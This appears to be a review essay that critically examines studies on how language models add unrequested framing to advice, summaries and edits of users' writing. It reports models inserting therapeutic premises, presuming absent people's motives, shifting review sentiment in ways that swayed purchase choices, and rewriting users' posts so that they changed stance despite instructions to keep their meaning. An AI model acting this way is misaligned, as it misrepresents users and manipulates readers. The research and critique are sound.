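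ChatGPT mostly used presuppositions to take a stance on an issue, while the politicians used them about as often to criticise opponents as to take a stance. Garassino and colleagues suggest that training against adversarial language may have led the model to avoid phrases like "your inhuman decree", but they couldn't test this without access to the training data.

We can learn only a little about ordinary answers from these results. A rally speech is supposed to take its own side's view for granted, so when a generated Le Pen speech calls for a Europe that defends its borders, the user has asked for that kind of assumption. Fixed phrases are most likely to carry over to ordinary answers. The generated speeches kept combining the same few verbs with objects suited to each politician, as in "build" a Europe that listens to its peoples, which implies that the present one doesn't. Personal notes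 have their own fixed phrases, such as "rebuild our trust", which takes for granted that somebody broke it. A model could produce that phrase simply because it is common in notes of reconciliation. But Garassino and colleagues didn't count presuppositions in notes or advice, and their results cover a single model that is now more than two years old.

### Therapeutic language in advice

Many stock phrases in advice come from therapy, and they often carry premises. "Your boundaries" is a definite description, so it takes for granted that the reader has set limits or ought to have, and "healing" implies that someone has been hurt.

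van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, measured this vocabulary in replies to 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit community where people describe their relationship problems to strangers. Four small, inexpensive models received only the body of each post, with no instructions. Van Nuenen compared their replies with the highest-voted comment that met a minimum length and score, counting words such as "boundaries", "healing", "trauma", "self-worth" and "therapist". The comments contained 2.4 such words per 1,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had 4.8, a DeepSeek V3 model 4.7, Ministral 8B 9.5 and GPT-4.1-nano 11.0.

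The models also spread the words more evenly across topics. On a post about splitting rent with a partner who earned more, the top comment advised dividing it in proportion to income, while a model's reply told the poster to "honor your own boundaries around financial security". To measure evenness, van Nuenen used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

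CV = *σ* / *μ*

Here *μ* is the average density of therapy words across topics, and *σ* is how far individual topics typically lie from that average. The coefficient was 0.39 for the models and 0.99 for the community.

The coefficient is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so it falls when the mean rises, even if the spread stays the same. Densities of 0, 2 and 4 on three topics have a mean of 2, a standard deviation of about 1.6 and a coefficient of about 0.8. Densities of 8, 10 and 12 have the same standard deviation but a coefficient of about 0.16. Something similar seems to have happened here. Multiplying each coefficient by the average density gives a spread of roughly 2.4 words per 1,000 tokens for the community and 2.9 for the models. This is only a rough check, because the densities are averages over posts and not over topics. Still, it suggests that the models varied their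 language with the topic about as much as the commenters did, but from a much higher starting point. The models used plenty of therapy words on every topic, including practical ones, where the commenters used hardly any.

Advice can also contain a premise. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling behaviour and told her to start planning her exit. GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling. Van Nuenen observes that this reply presupposes the relationship will continue. The reply also reframes the husband's behaviour as a problem the couple can talk through.

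### The community has a frame too

One could object that highly rated comments are not a neutral standard, and van Nuenen largely agrees. Readers upvote certainty and bluntness, so the comments are probably more extreme than advice from friends or family. Commenters who write "Leave him" assume that the poster can leave, but they have heard only one side of the story and can't check whether the poster has the money or a safe place to go.

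The objection most weakens the comparison of advice to leave. Van Nuenen counted words about leaving as a share of all words about leaving or staying. The share was 0.58 in the top comments and between 0.20 and 0.40 in the models' replies. He then selected 153 posts where at least 70 percent of the comments leaned towards leaving. In these, the share was 0.87 for the top comments and 0.34 to 0.57 for the models, and he takes the wider gap as a sign that the models hold back even in clear cases. But he chose those posts because the commenters had talked about leaving, which partly explains the high figure for the top comments. The models' figures also rose on these posts, Gemini's from 0.37 to 0.57. Controlling behaviour accounted for 28 percent of the selected posts but only 8 percent of the whole collection, so the commenters' agreement may partly reflect how closely a post matched a familiar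 story.

The vocabulary finding is more reliable because part of it needs no human baseline. GPT-4.1-nano used more than twice as many therapy words as DeepSeek on the same posts, so the posts can't have required them all. The count includes words that the poster had used first, which would not be unrequested. A better test would exclude those words, add other baselines such as replies from counsellors or friends, and include stronger models, since van Nuenen tested no flagship system and nothing from Anthropic.

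### The motives of people who aren't there

Advice about a conflict usually concerns someone who can't give their own account. A model may ask the user to consider that person's view without assuming what it is. Van Nuenen found that phrases like "understand his perspective" were 32 times as frequent in Ministral's replies as in the top comments. The comments had almost none, so Ministral still used only about one such phrase in every 3,000 characters. Models also differ in this habit. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared a sycophantic model with a non-sycophantic one in conversations about a conflict, and found that the sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often and was much less likely to suggest considering their perspective.

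A model assumes more when it tells the user what an absent person thinks. For *What Did They Mean?* (2026), Yuan, Han and colleagues wrote 24 prompts about ambiguous behaviour, such as a supervisor who has turned cold or a date who laughed all evening but didn't suggest meeting again. In March 2025, they gave the prompts to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash. In 29 of the 72 replies, the model settled on a single account of what had happened or what the other person meant. The researchers judged that 63 replies gave advice that presupposed one reading, and that only 9 preserved the uncertainty.

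That last figure is doubtful. The researchers counted a reply only if it contained neither advice that presupposed one reading nor hedged language that still favoured one. By their own counts, nine replies avoided such advice, eight from Claude and one from GPT-4o. But 22 of Claude's 24 replies had the hedged language, so at most three replies could have met both conditions. The coding also seems strict in places. In a case about an unpaid debt, the researchers counted Gemini's suggestion of a direct but gentle conversation as presupposing a reading, although asking a friend about a debt could also show whether they forgot. One person coded all the replies, and the researchers reported no agreement score.

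Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, used a larger set of 690 simulated queries in which one party to a minor conflict asks who was wrong. None of the four models they tested ever declined to judge, even though each query gave only one side. To measure inferences about beliefs and feelings, they counted verbs such as "think" and "know". More than five of these verbs appeared in 67.6 percent of replies from Llama 3.3 70B and 18.3 percent of those from GPT-4.1 Mini. The count is a crude measure because it also includes statements about the model itself, such as "I understand", but it does apply to replies like "They didn't mean to hurt you", which present a guess about somebody's intention as a fact.

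More recent results are less one-sided. In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models 604 ambiguous social episodes and asked for plausible explanations. A judge model rated under 5 percent of the explanations in the first replies as highly certain. The request probably kept that share low, since it asked for a numbered list of explanations rather than a single answer to a question like "What does that tell you?", which Yuan and colleagues used.

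What users said about themselves also changed the explanations. When the narrator mentioned symptoms of depression, the share of negative explanations in the first replies rose from 30.5 to 38.9 percent for the same episode. Explanations that reflected on the narrator, however, became slightly more favourable.

Fong and colleagues then repeated the question three more times without adding any facts. They rated each explanation that reflected on the narrator −1, 0 or 1 for unfavourable, neutral or favourable, then multiplied that by 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for possible, likely or highly certain. "You probably did nothing wrong" would score 2/3. With no mention of symptoms, the average score rose from 3.8 percent of the maximum in the first reply to 17.7 percent in the fourth. With symptoms of social anxiety, it rose from 5.2 to 23.4 percent. The last prompt asked for a clearer answer, which explains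 some of the increase. But when the models received that same request without the earlier exchange, their answers were less certain and less favourable to the narrator.

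## Added framing in summaries, and how it differs from ordinary drift

Users can check a summary against the source they supplied, unlike an answer about what a friend's silence means. But a mismatch alone doesn't show that the model added a frame, because the model has to leave out most of the text and may drop or garble something important.

### Two summaries of one notice

Suppose a town council publishes this notice:

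> The council closed the Mill Lane footbridge on Monday after an inspector found rust on two of its six supports. The inspector thought the bridge was probably safe but asked for a second opinion. The council expects to reopen it within three weeks. Until then, the walk to the station will take about ten minutes longer.

One summary reads, "On Tuesday the council closed the Mill Lane footbridge for three weeks because its supports are rusty." This is ordinary summarisation drift, with errors and omissions but no suggestion of who is to blame. The day is wrong, and "for three weeks" turns an expectation into a fact. "Its supports" is an overgeneralisation, because only two of the six are rusty. The sentence also omits the inspector's opinion and the longer walk.

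Another summary reads, "The council has finally acted on the neglected Mill Lane footbridge, closing it on Monday after an inspector found rust on two supports." The day and the number of supports are right. But "neglected" blames whoever looks after the bridge, and "finally" implies that the council should have acted sooner. Neither idea is in the notice. This summary has fewer factual mistakes than the drifting one, but a user who wanted a line for the neighbourhood newsletter would be sending out a complaint.

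### Three tests

The easiest way to tell added framing from ordinary drift is to mark each word in the summary that blames, praises or explains, and look for its counterpart in the source. "Neglected" has no counterpart, so the summary has added an evaluation. "Rusty" does have one, and the summary has only lost detail by applying the word too widely.

A reader can also ask the model to rewrite the notice at its full length, which removes the need to compress. The model would then probably restore "expects to reopen". If "neglected" remains, lack of space can't explain it. Edits of a user's own text allow this test on a large scale, since an edit doesn't have to shorten anything.

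A single harsh adjective might still be an accident, so the remaining test looks at many texts. Accidents should make some councils look worse and others better, whereas a habit would push most summaries the same way. Let *s* be a score for how favourable a text is to the council, from −2 to +2, and let *d* be the summary's score minus the source's. Over *n* texts,

directional bias = (*d*₁ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*

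average absolute change = (|*d*₁| + … + |*d*ₙ|) / *n*

Two invented models show how far these can come apart.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Change on notice 1 | +2 | −1 |
| Change on notice 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Change on notice 3 | +1 | −1 |
| Change on notice 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Directional bias | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average absolute change | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Model A has no directional bias, but it changes the notices three times as much as Model B. Its first summary is far too positive and its second is too negative, so someone who reads only the first is misled. Model B's changes are small, but they all make the council look worse, so a regular reader may slowly come to think less of it.

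An average of zero can also hide a pattern. If a model makes every enthusiastic text less favourable and every angry one less critical, the changes may cancel out. To see the pattern, one has to average the results for favourable and critical source texts separately.

### Where the line blurs

Leaving something out can also frame a text. If a summary of the notice omits that the inspector thought the bridge was probably safe, the bridge sounds dangerous. The evaluation test doesn't detect this kind of framing because it checks for additions.

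Overgeneralisation complicates the test across many texts because it gives ordinary drift a direction too. Dropping "probably", "about" or "two of its six" nearly always makes a claim stronger. A model that summarises a thousand inspection reports might make most of the structures sound worse than they are just by losing qualifiers, without any slant against the people who maintain them. The reader is misled either way, but the remedy differs, since asking the model to keep qualifiers should help with this drift but would do little to stop it adding words like "neglected".

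Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) treat framing as unavoidable in human communication, so asking for a summary with no frame makes little sense. A better standard is what a careful person would write from the same source at the same length.

### Why faithfulness checks can miss a shift in emphasis

A standard faithfulness check splits a summary into separate claims and asks whether the source supports each one. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims. Both of these summaries of the notice would get full marks, or very nearly:

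- "The council has closed the Mill Lane footbridge, although an inspector thought it probably safe, and the walk to the station will take longer."
- "The council closed the Mill Lane footbridge after an inspector found rust on two supports and asked for a second opinion."

The council sounds fussy in one summary and prudent in the other. Checking the claims one at a time can't reveal this difference, because emphasis depends on which claims appear together and in what order.

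The problem grows with the length of the source. Suppose a product review makes five points in favour and five against, and a summary copies three of them. There are 120 possible summaries, and all of them get a perfect score. Ten contain only praise and ten only complaints. A coverage check that counts every point equally also gives them all the same score, since each covers three points out of ten. It would help only if somebody had first decided which points matter most.

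Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, note that existing evaluations of summaries concentrate on factuality, coherence and coverage, and that a summary can do well on these and still convey a particular perspective. In one of their examples, a human wrote that, according to a study, donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. A model wrote of the same news story that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal" over meat products "that contain animals". The model's sentence shows both drift and framing. It drifted by dropping the species and the study, leaving the absurd complaint that meat contains animals, and it added framing with the words "growing" and "scandal".

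### Framing in one-sentence news summaries

To measure how common this is, Pastorino and Moosavi collected 15,499 summaries that 27 systems had generated from BBC News articles. The articles come from XSum, a dataset that pairs each article with a one-sentence summary written by a person. A summary counted as framed if it presented the story from an identifiable angle, for example by emphasizing details selectively, using evaluative wording or assigning responsibility. It counted as not framed if it only conveyed the core event.

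A jury of three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo) classified each summary as framed or not framed by majority vote. A linguist who specialises in framing labelled 320 of the summaries, settling doubtful cases with a second expert. The jury and the experts agreed with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.61, well above chance but far from perfect. The experts found framing in 77.8 percent of the summaries that the jury had labelled "framed" and in 16.3 percent of those it had labelled "not framed". Pastorino and Moosavi therefore counted each summary as 0.778 or 0.163 of a framed summary, depending on the jury's vote, and averaged these values. A system would therefore score 16.3 percent even if the jury labelled none of its summaries "framed".

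In the human-written summaries, which are the baseline, people framed about 53 percent of political stories, the highest rate for any topic. Nearly all the larger models exceeded that rate. People framed 31 percent of health and science stories, the lowest rate, and many of the larger models exceeded that too. Small models such as BART often framed less than people did, but their summaries were also worse, and some may have been too garbled to have an angle.

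Training seems to matter more than size. Models fine-tuned on the human summaries in XSum had lower framing rates than the versions they started from, by roughly 8 to 19 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval). Within a model family, larger models tended to frame slightly less (a correlation of −0.44), although large models as a group framed more than small ones. The fine-tuned models had to compress the same kind of article as the others, so compression alone can't easily explain the difference. More likely, general training leaves models with a tendency to write dramatic or interpretive sentences, and examples of plain news writing reduce it.

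Framed summaries were longer on average, at 147 words against 83, which slightly complicates that reading. The summaries were one sentence long, so 147 and 83 look more like character counts. The correlation between length and framing was weak, at 0.19.

A bigger limitation is that the jury and the experts judged whether a summary was framed, not whether its frame came from the article. If the BBC story described a growing scandal, a summary that repeats the phrase is framed but faithful. The human summaries partly control for this, since their writers started from the same articles, but the rates still don't measure unrequested framing. The jury might also recognise a frame more easily in fluent model prose than in a journalist's, and the correction wouldn't account for this because the experts labelled only generated summaries. The 27 systems include GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4, LLaMA and Claude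 models from 2024 or earlier, so the benchmark gives no rates for current ones.

### Changes of sentiment in reviews and interviews

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 broadcast interviews from NPR and CNN in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, a study from the University of California San Diego. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and its summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the study counted a framing change whenever the two labels differed. Averaged over all the models, this happened in 26.42 percent of cases.

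That figure covers both kinds of text. The models' rates average about 22 percent for reviews and 30 percent for interviews. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, breaks down the changes for four of the models. This table gives percentages of all summaries, where "up" means a change towards positive and "down" a change towards negative.

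| Model | Reviews, up | Reviews, down | Interviews, up | Interviews, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.9 | 8.1 | 14.2 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.6 | 7.3 | 12.0 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5 | 8.0 | 11.6 | 10.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.7 | 23.8 | 16.4 | 9.8 |

GPT-3.5-turbo behaves much like the invented Model A. It changed the label of 16 percent of the reviews, but almost as many went up as down. Only Phi-3-mini clearly leaned in one direction on reviews, towards the negative. For all four models, well over half of the changed reviews ended up neutral. Summaries that lose the emotional tone of the original would produce that result, so many of these changes may be drift rather than added judgement.

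The labels are another source of doubt. GPT-4o-mini matched the customers' star ratings on 92 percent of a separate sample of 500 reviews. If it erred independently on a review and its summary, the two labels would differ about 15 percent of the time even when the sentiment hadn't changed. Three of the models changed between 14.5 and 16 percent of the reviews. The errors are probably not independent, since a review that is hard to classify tends to have a summary that is too, so the true noise should be below 15 percent. Even so, the review figures for those three models are weak evidence of real change.

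The paper's example shows the difficulty. A customer praises a tablet's apps, looks and speed, complains about its storage and connection, and ends by saying that he is disappointed and will return it. GPT-4o-mini rated the review neutral but rated GPT-3.5-turbo's summary of it negative. The summary mentions the customisation and the apps, lists the faults and reports the return, all of which the review supports. It leaves out that the tablet was light and often fast, but a negative summary seems reasonable when the customer is returning the product.

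Sentiment is also a narrow measure of framing. Two summaries can be equally negative even if one blames the council for a rusty bridge and the other blames the builder. Measuring sentiment would also miss most of the reframings that matter in personal messages, where the new description may be as warm as the old one.

A reviewer objected that a shift in tone can be reasonable editorial judgement, and that without human summaries for comparison nobody can tell whether the models do worse than people. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary of a review should keep the customer's judgement, and that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The editor accepted this argument for reviews but not for interviews, because there would be no reason to summarise an interview if every part were equally valid. The editor seems right, which makes the higher rate for interviews harder to interpret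 than the lower rate for reviews. Alessa and colleagues agreed that their study doesn't show whether models are better or worse than human summarisers.

They also found that 10.12 percent of summaries resembled the first third of their source noticeably more than the middle third. For a review that opens with praise and ends with complaints, such a summary would be too favourable, even though the review supported every statement in it.

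None of the 18 remedies tested worked everywhere. Telling Llama 3 8B not to omit anything or alter the sentiment reduced changes on interviews from 21.9 to 21.0 percent, but increased them on reviews from 14.5 to 15.2 percent. The best result on reviews, 13.6 percent, came from making negative words less likely while the model wrote. Such a remedy could reduce the number of changes and still introduce its own bias, because it always steers the model away from negative wording.

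Newer models did no better. Alessa and colleagues also tested two models from 2025, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 27B. Qwen3 changed the sentiment of 27.8 percent of the reviews and 45.9 percent of the interviews, and Gemma 3 changed the sentiment of 26.5 percent and 41.9 percent. The study includes no flagship commercial model from 2025 or 2026.

### What the purchase experiment compared

The paper's best-known finding is that people are "32% more likely" to buy a product after reading a generated summary than after reading the original review. The experiment was narrower than that wording suggests. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the researchers picked examples with extreme framing changes, in which the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. They recruited 70 people, who read either original reviews or generated summaries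 of products such as headsets and radios.

Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that participants chose the product 83.7 percent of the time after reading the altered summaries and 52.3 percent after the originals. The 32-point difference comes from rounding these shares to 84 and 52, and the relative increase is about 60 percent. Participants were also willing to pay 4.5 percent more. They only stated their choices and did not buy anything.

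ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* adds that participants chose between two manufacturers' versions of each product. If so, a share of 52.3 percent is close to the 50 percent expected from people with no preference, and the altered summaries gave participants a strong one.

The difference is large and very unlikely to be due to chance, although the reported test probably overstates the certainty. Its chi-squared value of 78 is too high for 70 people making one choice each, so each person must have made several, and the test treats those choices as independent.

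The summaries also differ from the customers' reviews in more than sentiment. They are shorter and tidier, which alone might make a product more appealing. Testing summaries that kept the original sentiment would have separated the two effects. Still, people were willing to pay more for the product as well as more likely to choose it, and it would be surprising if changing a review from negative to positive made no difference to buyers.

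We can't tell from the experiment how much the average summary affects buyers. For the four older models, only about 4 percent of review summaries changed from neutral or negative to positive. If each of those raised the chance of a purchase by 31 percentage points, the average over all summaries would rise by a little over one point, before subtracting the effect of summaries that made a product look worse.

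## Changes of position when a model edits a user's text

An edited text, unlike most summaries, appears under the user's name, so readers will attribute any judgement the model adds to the user.

### An essay trial with an optional chatbot

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) paid 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write without a model and 55 to write with a GPT-4o-mini chat window that participants could use however they liked. GPT-4o then labelled each essay as for, against or neutral.

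Of the 55 people who could use the chatbot, 28 had it write little or none of their text, and 27 relied on it heavily. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among the heavy users than in the control group. This increase is relative, so if 40 percent of the control essays were neutral, about 68 percent of the heavy users' essays would be. Abdulhai and colleagues also describe the result as a 70 percent change in stance, which wrongly suggests that seven in ten writers gave up a position.

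The heavy users selected themselves, so the comparison isn't randomised. People who don't care much about the question may be more likely to rely heavily on a chatbot, and also more likely to write a neutral essay even without one. A randomised comparison would compare all 55 people with access to the 45 without. If the 28 light users were neutral about as often as the controls, the increase across all 55 would be about 34 percent (68.9 × 27/55), and a trial of this size might well be too small to distinguish that from chance.

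Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the generated essays "fail to convey users' actual opinions". But their questionnaires asked about AI and writing, not about money and happiness, so they had no record of participants' prior views on the topic. The participants' ratings of their essays are better evidence that something was lost. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than controls rated theirs, although both groups were about equally satisfied with them.

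In the published transcripts, some of the neutrality seems to come from caveats the model added. One participant asked, "How does money lead to happiness?", which assumes that it does. GPT-4o-mini replied that the relationship was "complex and multifaceted" and that money doesn't guarantee happiness, then listed seven ways it can help. The participant's essay argued that money can lead to happiness but isn't the main factor. The caveat is reasonable, but someone who wants to argue one side didn't ask for it.

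That participant counted as a light user. So did another who asked for help making a draft clearer and copied the model's suggested opening word for word, including a sentence saying the answer may depend on "various factors". The draft had already made a similar point in plainer words, so the idea was the user's, but the light users' essays still contained some of the model's text.

### Revisions of essays written before ChatGPT

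People who let a chatbot write their essay may not have had much to say, so Abdulhai and colleagues also studied essays that people had already written. These came from 86 university students who, in 2021, drafted arguments for or against self-driving cars and revised them after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. This comparison is stronger than the trial's because each draft has both a human revision and several generated ones.

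The study measured the changes using embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content lie close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further and mostly in the same direction, into a region where none of the human essays lay.

In one of the examples, Claude edited a student's text for grammar. The student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready for self-driving cars. In the edited version, "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", and America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently and "truly reap their advantages". The edit reverses the student's weighing of pros and cons, drops the "perhaps" and turns doubt about the cars into an argument for delaying them. That argument makes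 little sense, since drawbacks that don't outweigh the benefits are no reason to wait. The reversal may therefore be a slip made while replacing "perks" and "cons" with more formal words. But a student who asked only for a grammar check might not reread the conclusion.

The experiment doesn't show that grammar edits usually do this. In the main analysis, the request to revise for grammar came with the expert's comments, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording. Those comments probably caused most of the shift, which was 0.033 on the embedding scale for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5-mini. Without them, grammar edits moved the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013.

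The results for "minimal" edits are also weaker than they sound, because the prompt asked the models to rewrite the essay and "keep to a similar word count", which allows them to change nearly everything. These rewrites moved the essays by 0.23 to 0.31 on a second embedding scale, which is not comparable with the first. Requests to expand the essay moved them by 0.20 to 0.38 on the same scale.

Abdulhai and colleagues report that the edits pushed the essays towards supporting self-driving cars. Essays in the trial had moved towards neutrality, so the two experiments don't show that models generally make writing more neutral. The tasks may explain the difference, since "it depends" is a natural answer to the question about money, whereas the students were writing opinion pieces that had to take a side.

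The claim about cars also rests on a qualitative reading, and the published examples are mixed. GPT-5-mini reduced one student's four objections to a remark that the technology is "imperfect", but that student already favoured the cars. Gemini replaced another student's reference to *Back to the Future* with a sentence about the cars' "complex dual potential", which is closer to neutral. Labelling every draft and revision as for, against or neutral, as the trial did, would have shown how often the models changed a student's position.

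### What a request to keep the writer's voice prevents

A user who dislikes such changes can ask the model to preserve their voice. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) tested how well this works on 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, from oral histories, Reddit and similar sources. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revised each story under three prompts: to improve it while preserving its meaning, to simply rewrite it, and to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone".

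He measured 13 features of style, such as word length, contractions and first-person pronouns. For each feature he calculated Cohen's *d*, which divides the average change by a measure of how much the values vary. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. The table gives the average *d* over all 13 features, ignoring the direction of each change.

| Model | Improve, keep the meaning | Rewrite | Improve, keep the voice |
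|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |

Asking the model to keep the writer's voice reduced the average change by 32 percent, but 11 of the 13 features still moved in the same direction as they did without that instruction. The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. GPT-5.4 changed the stories less without the voice instruction than Claude or Gemini did with it.

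The voice instruction limited what the models added more than what they removed. It reduced the increase in emotional words and in word length by about 55 percent, but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and function words (such as "the" and "of") by only 10 to 15 percent. The exception was contractions, which the models nearly stopped removing when given the instruction.

Some of the other changes affect how the writer explains the story. Under the ordinary improvement prompt, the rewrites contained more phrases such as "looking back" and "I now realize", and fewer causal words such as "because". Adding "I now realize" can introduce a premise, because it implies that the writer has since learned something. Both changes persisted when van Nuenen asked for the writer's voice to be preserved.

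In one case, an instruction to preserve the writer's voice seems to have led Claude to make the narrator more expressive instead. The writer described noticing that a stranger on a chat server had changed their display name to "disgusting trash". The writer became worried, sent a message and felt happy to have made someone's day better. Claude's version gives the writer a "deep, almost instinctive need" to see people doing okay, and ends by claiming that the kindness was "exactly what another person needed to hear". The original mentions a love of keeping people happy, but not an instinctive need, and the writer couldn't know exactly what the stranger needed.

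van Nuenen measured style, not opinion. He also compared embeddings of the originals and the rewrites, and found similarities of 0.84 to 0.90, against 0.22 for unrelated stories. From this he concluded that the models had mainly changed the form and kept the content. Yet Abdulhai and colleagues, using the same embedding model for part of their analysis, took the shifts in their essays as a change of meaning.

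General similarity between the original and edited texts can't establish whether the writer's position has changed. Swapping "perks" and "cons" in an essay reverses its conclusion but leaves nearly every other word in place, so the embedding may hardly change. Making the wording more formal can change the embedding more, even if the writer's position stays the same. Detecting a change of position requires a measure that places each text on a scale between the two sides of an issue.

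### Scoring the opinion before and after an edit

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) built such a measure in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They imitated a LinkedIn feature, since discontinued, that offered to improve a user's post. They asked nine models to improve tweets for and against abortion, atheism, feminism, action on climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The models had a standing instruction to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning". In a second task, the models turned single-sentence arguments on topics such as gun control into posts. Eight of the models were open models from the Gemma, GPT, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families, and the ninth was GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model.

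Each text received an opinion score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Five classifiers, each with a different embedding model, compared the text with the average of the human texts in favour and the average of those against. The researchers then averaged the five results, giving more weight to the more accurate classifiers. If *x* is the score of the original and *y* the score of the edited version, the bias of that edit is

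β = *y* − *x*

For example, one person tweeted, with the hashtag "#feminist", that trying to improve the world for everyone apparently made them ugly. The tweet scored 0.704. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote it to say that the writer was "proud to stand up" for such a world and "unapologetically beautiful". That version scored 0.965, a bias of 0.261. The edited tweet was still feminist, but the edit had turned a bitter remark about insults into a cheerful declaration.

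The score measures how confident the classifiers are that a text is in favour, not how strongly the writer feels. Editing raised the score of a tweet that asked Clinton's campaign to stop sending emails, but promised to vote for her anyway, from 0.718 to 0.984. Both versions make the same joke and the same promise, so the edit mostly made the support easier to recognise. Clearer writing would not by itself produce a directional bias, because it should raise the scores of favourable posts and lower those of critical ones, and the two effects would roughly cancel in a balanced sample. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore sampled up to 200 posts from each side of every topic.

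Each model edited every post 15 times, with five responses to each of three prompts. Fifteen edits of one odd tweet are weaker evidence than single edits of 15 different tweets, so the researchers estimated the average with a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for repeated measurements. It can be written as

β = μ + γ*s* + *u* + *v* + ε

μ is the average bias, and γ*s* allows the bias to differ between posts that were originally for and against. *u* is the tendency of a particular post to shift whenever a model edits it, *v* is the corresponding tendency for a particular prompt, and ε is the remaining variation. If one post changes a lot in all 15 edits, *u* accounts for most of that change, so it has little effect on μ.

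One of the three prompts asked the models to make the post "more engaging", which invites a stronger statement. The regression accounts for differences between prompts, but the average bias still includes the effect of this request. Every condition included the instruction to keep the meaning, so the experiment doesn't show how much that instruction helped.

### Which way the edits lean

Gemma 3 12B's edits shifted posts in favour of the topic on five of the six Twitter topics, and against it on atheism. The other models followed broadly the same pattern, though the bias was too small to distinguish from zero for a few combinations of model and topic. Gemma's edits favoured both Clinton and Trump, so a simple political lean doesn't explain the pattern. A tendency to make posts warmer would explain why the edits favoured both candidates, but not why they tended to shift drafts on the death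 penalty against it.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked the models directly for a statement on each topic. The opinions in these statements correlated with the biases in the edits at *r* = 0.41, so differences in stated opinion account for about a sixth of the variation in bias (*r*² ≈ 0.17). The models also resembled one another, so the model-topic pairs provide weaker evidence for the correlation than the same number of independent pairs would.

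Atheism is the clearest exception. When asked directly, the models wrote favourable statements about it, but their edits tended to move posts against it. The examples suggest that this happens because the edits make posts warmer and politer. Many of the posts classed as against atheism are devout, and a warmer version is more religious. Some of those in favour mock religion, and making them politer removes the criticism. Gemma rewrote "Jesus is not dead, he wasn't real" as a post about how his story "continues to inspire and challenge us today". If this is the cause, models can produce a bias against atheism without holding anything like an opinion against it, and asking a model for its views would be a poor way to predict its edits.

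### Posts that change sides

These average biases exclude every edit that moved a post across the midpoint of 0.5, because users would be unlikely to publish the opposite of what they meant. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) write in an announcement of the study, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, that models "consistently changed the direction" of posts. Readers could take this to mean that most posts changed sides, but the main analysis covers only posts that didn't.

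Tsirtsis and colleagues report the excluded cases separately. The table gives the percentage of posts on each side that switched to the other side, for Gemma 3 12B and GPT-5.6 Luna. The last two topics come from the drafting task.

| Topic | Gemma, for to against | Gemma, against to for | Luna, for to against | Luna, against to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 1.7 | 16.6 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| Climate change | 6.4 | 56.7 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
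| Feminism | 0.4 | 60.8 | 0.9 | 18.8 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7 | 11.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Donald Trump | 7.9 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Atheism | 19.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Gun control | 0.2 | 31.6 | 0.6 | 20.8 |
| Death penalty | 21.8 | 0.3 | 11.2 | 1.6 |

Luna reversed far fewer posts on most topics, and its few reversals on atheism mostly went in the opposite direction. But it still turned about a fifth of the arguments against gun control into posts supporting it. The editing experiments included no other closed model, so they don't cover Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini.

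Some reversals look like misreadings. One tweet read, "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING. #climatechangehoax". Ministral 3 8B took the sarcasm literally and wrote a worried post ending in "#ClimateAction". Other reversals are harder to explain that way, such as when Llama 3.1 8B turned a tweet with the hashtag "#AbortionIsMurder" into one with "#ProChoice". A user would probably notice that change, but might miss a smaller one, such as a sarcastic post becoming milder.

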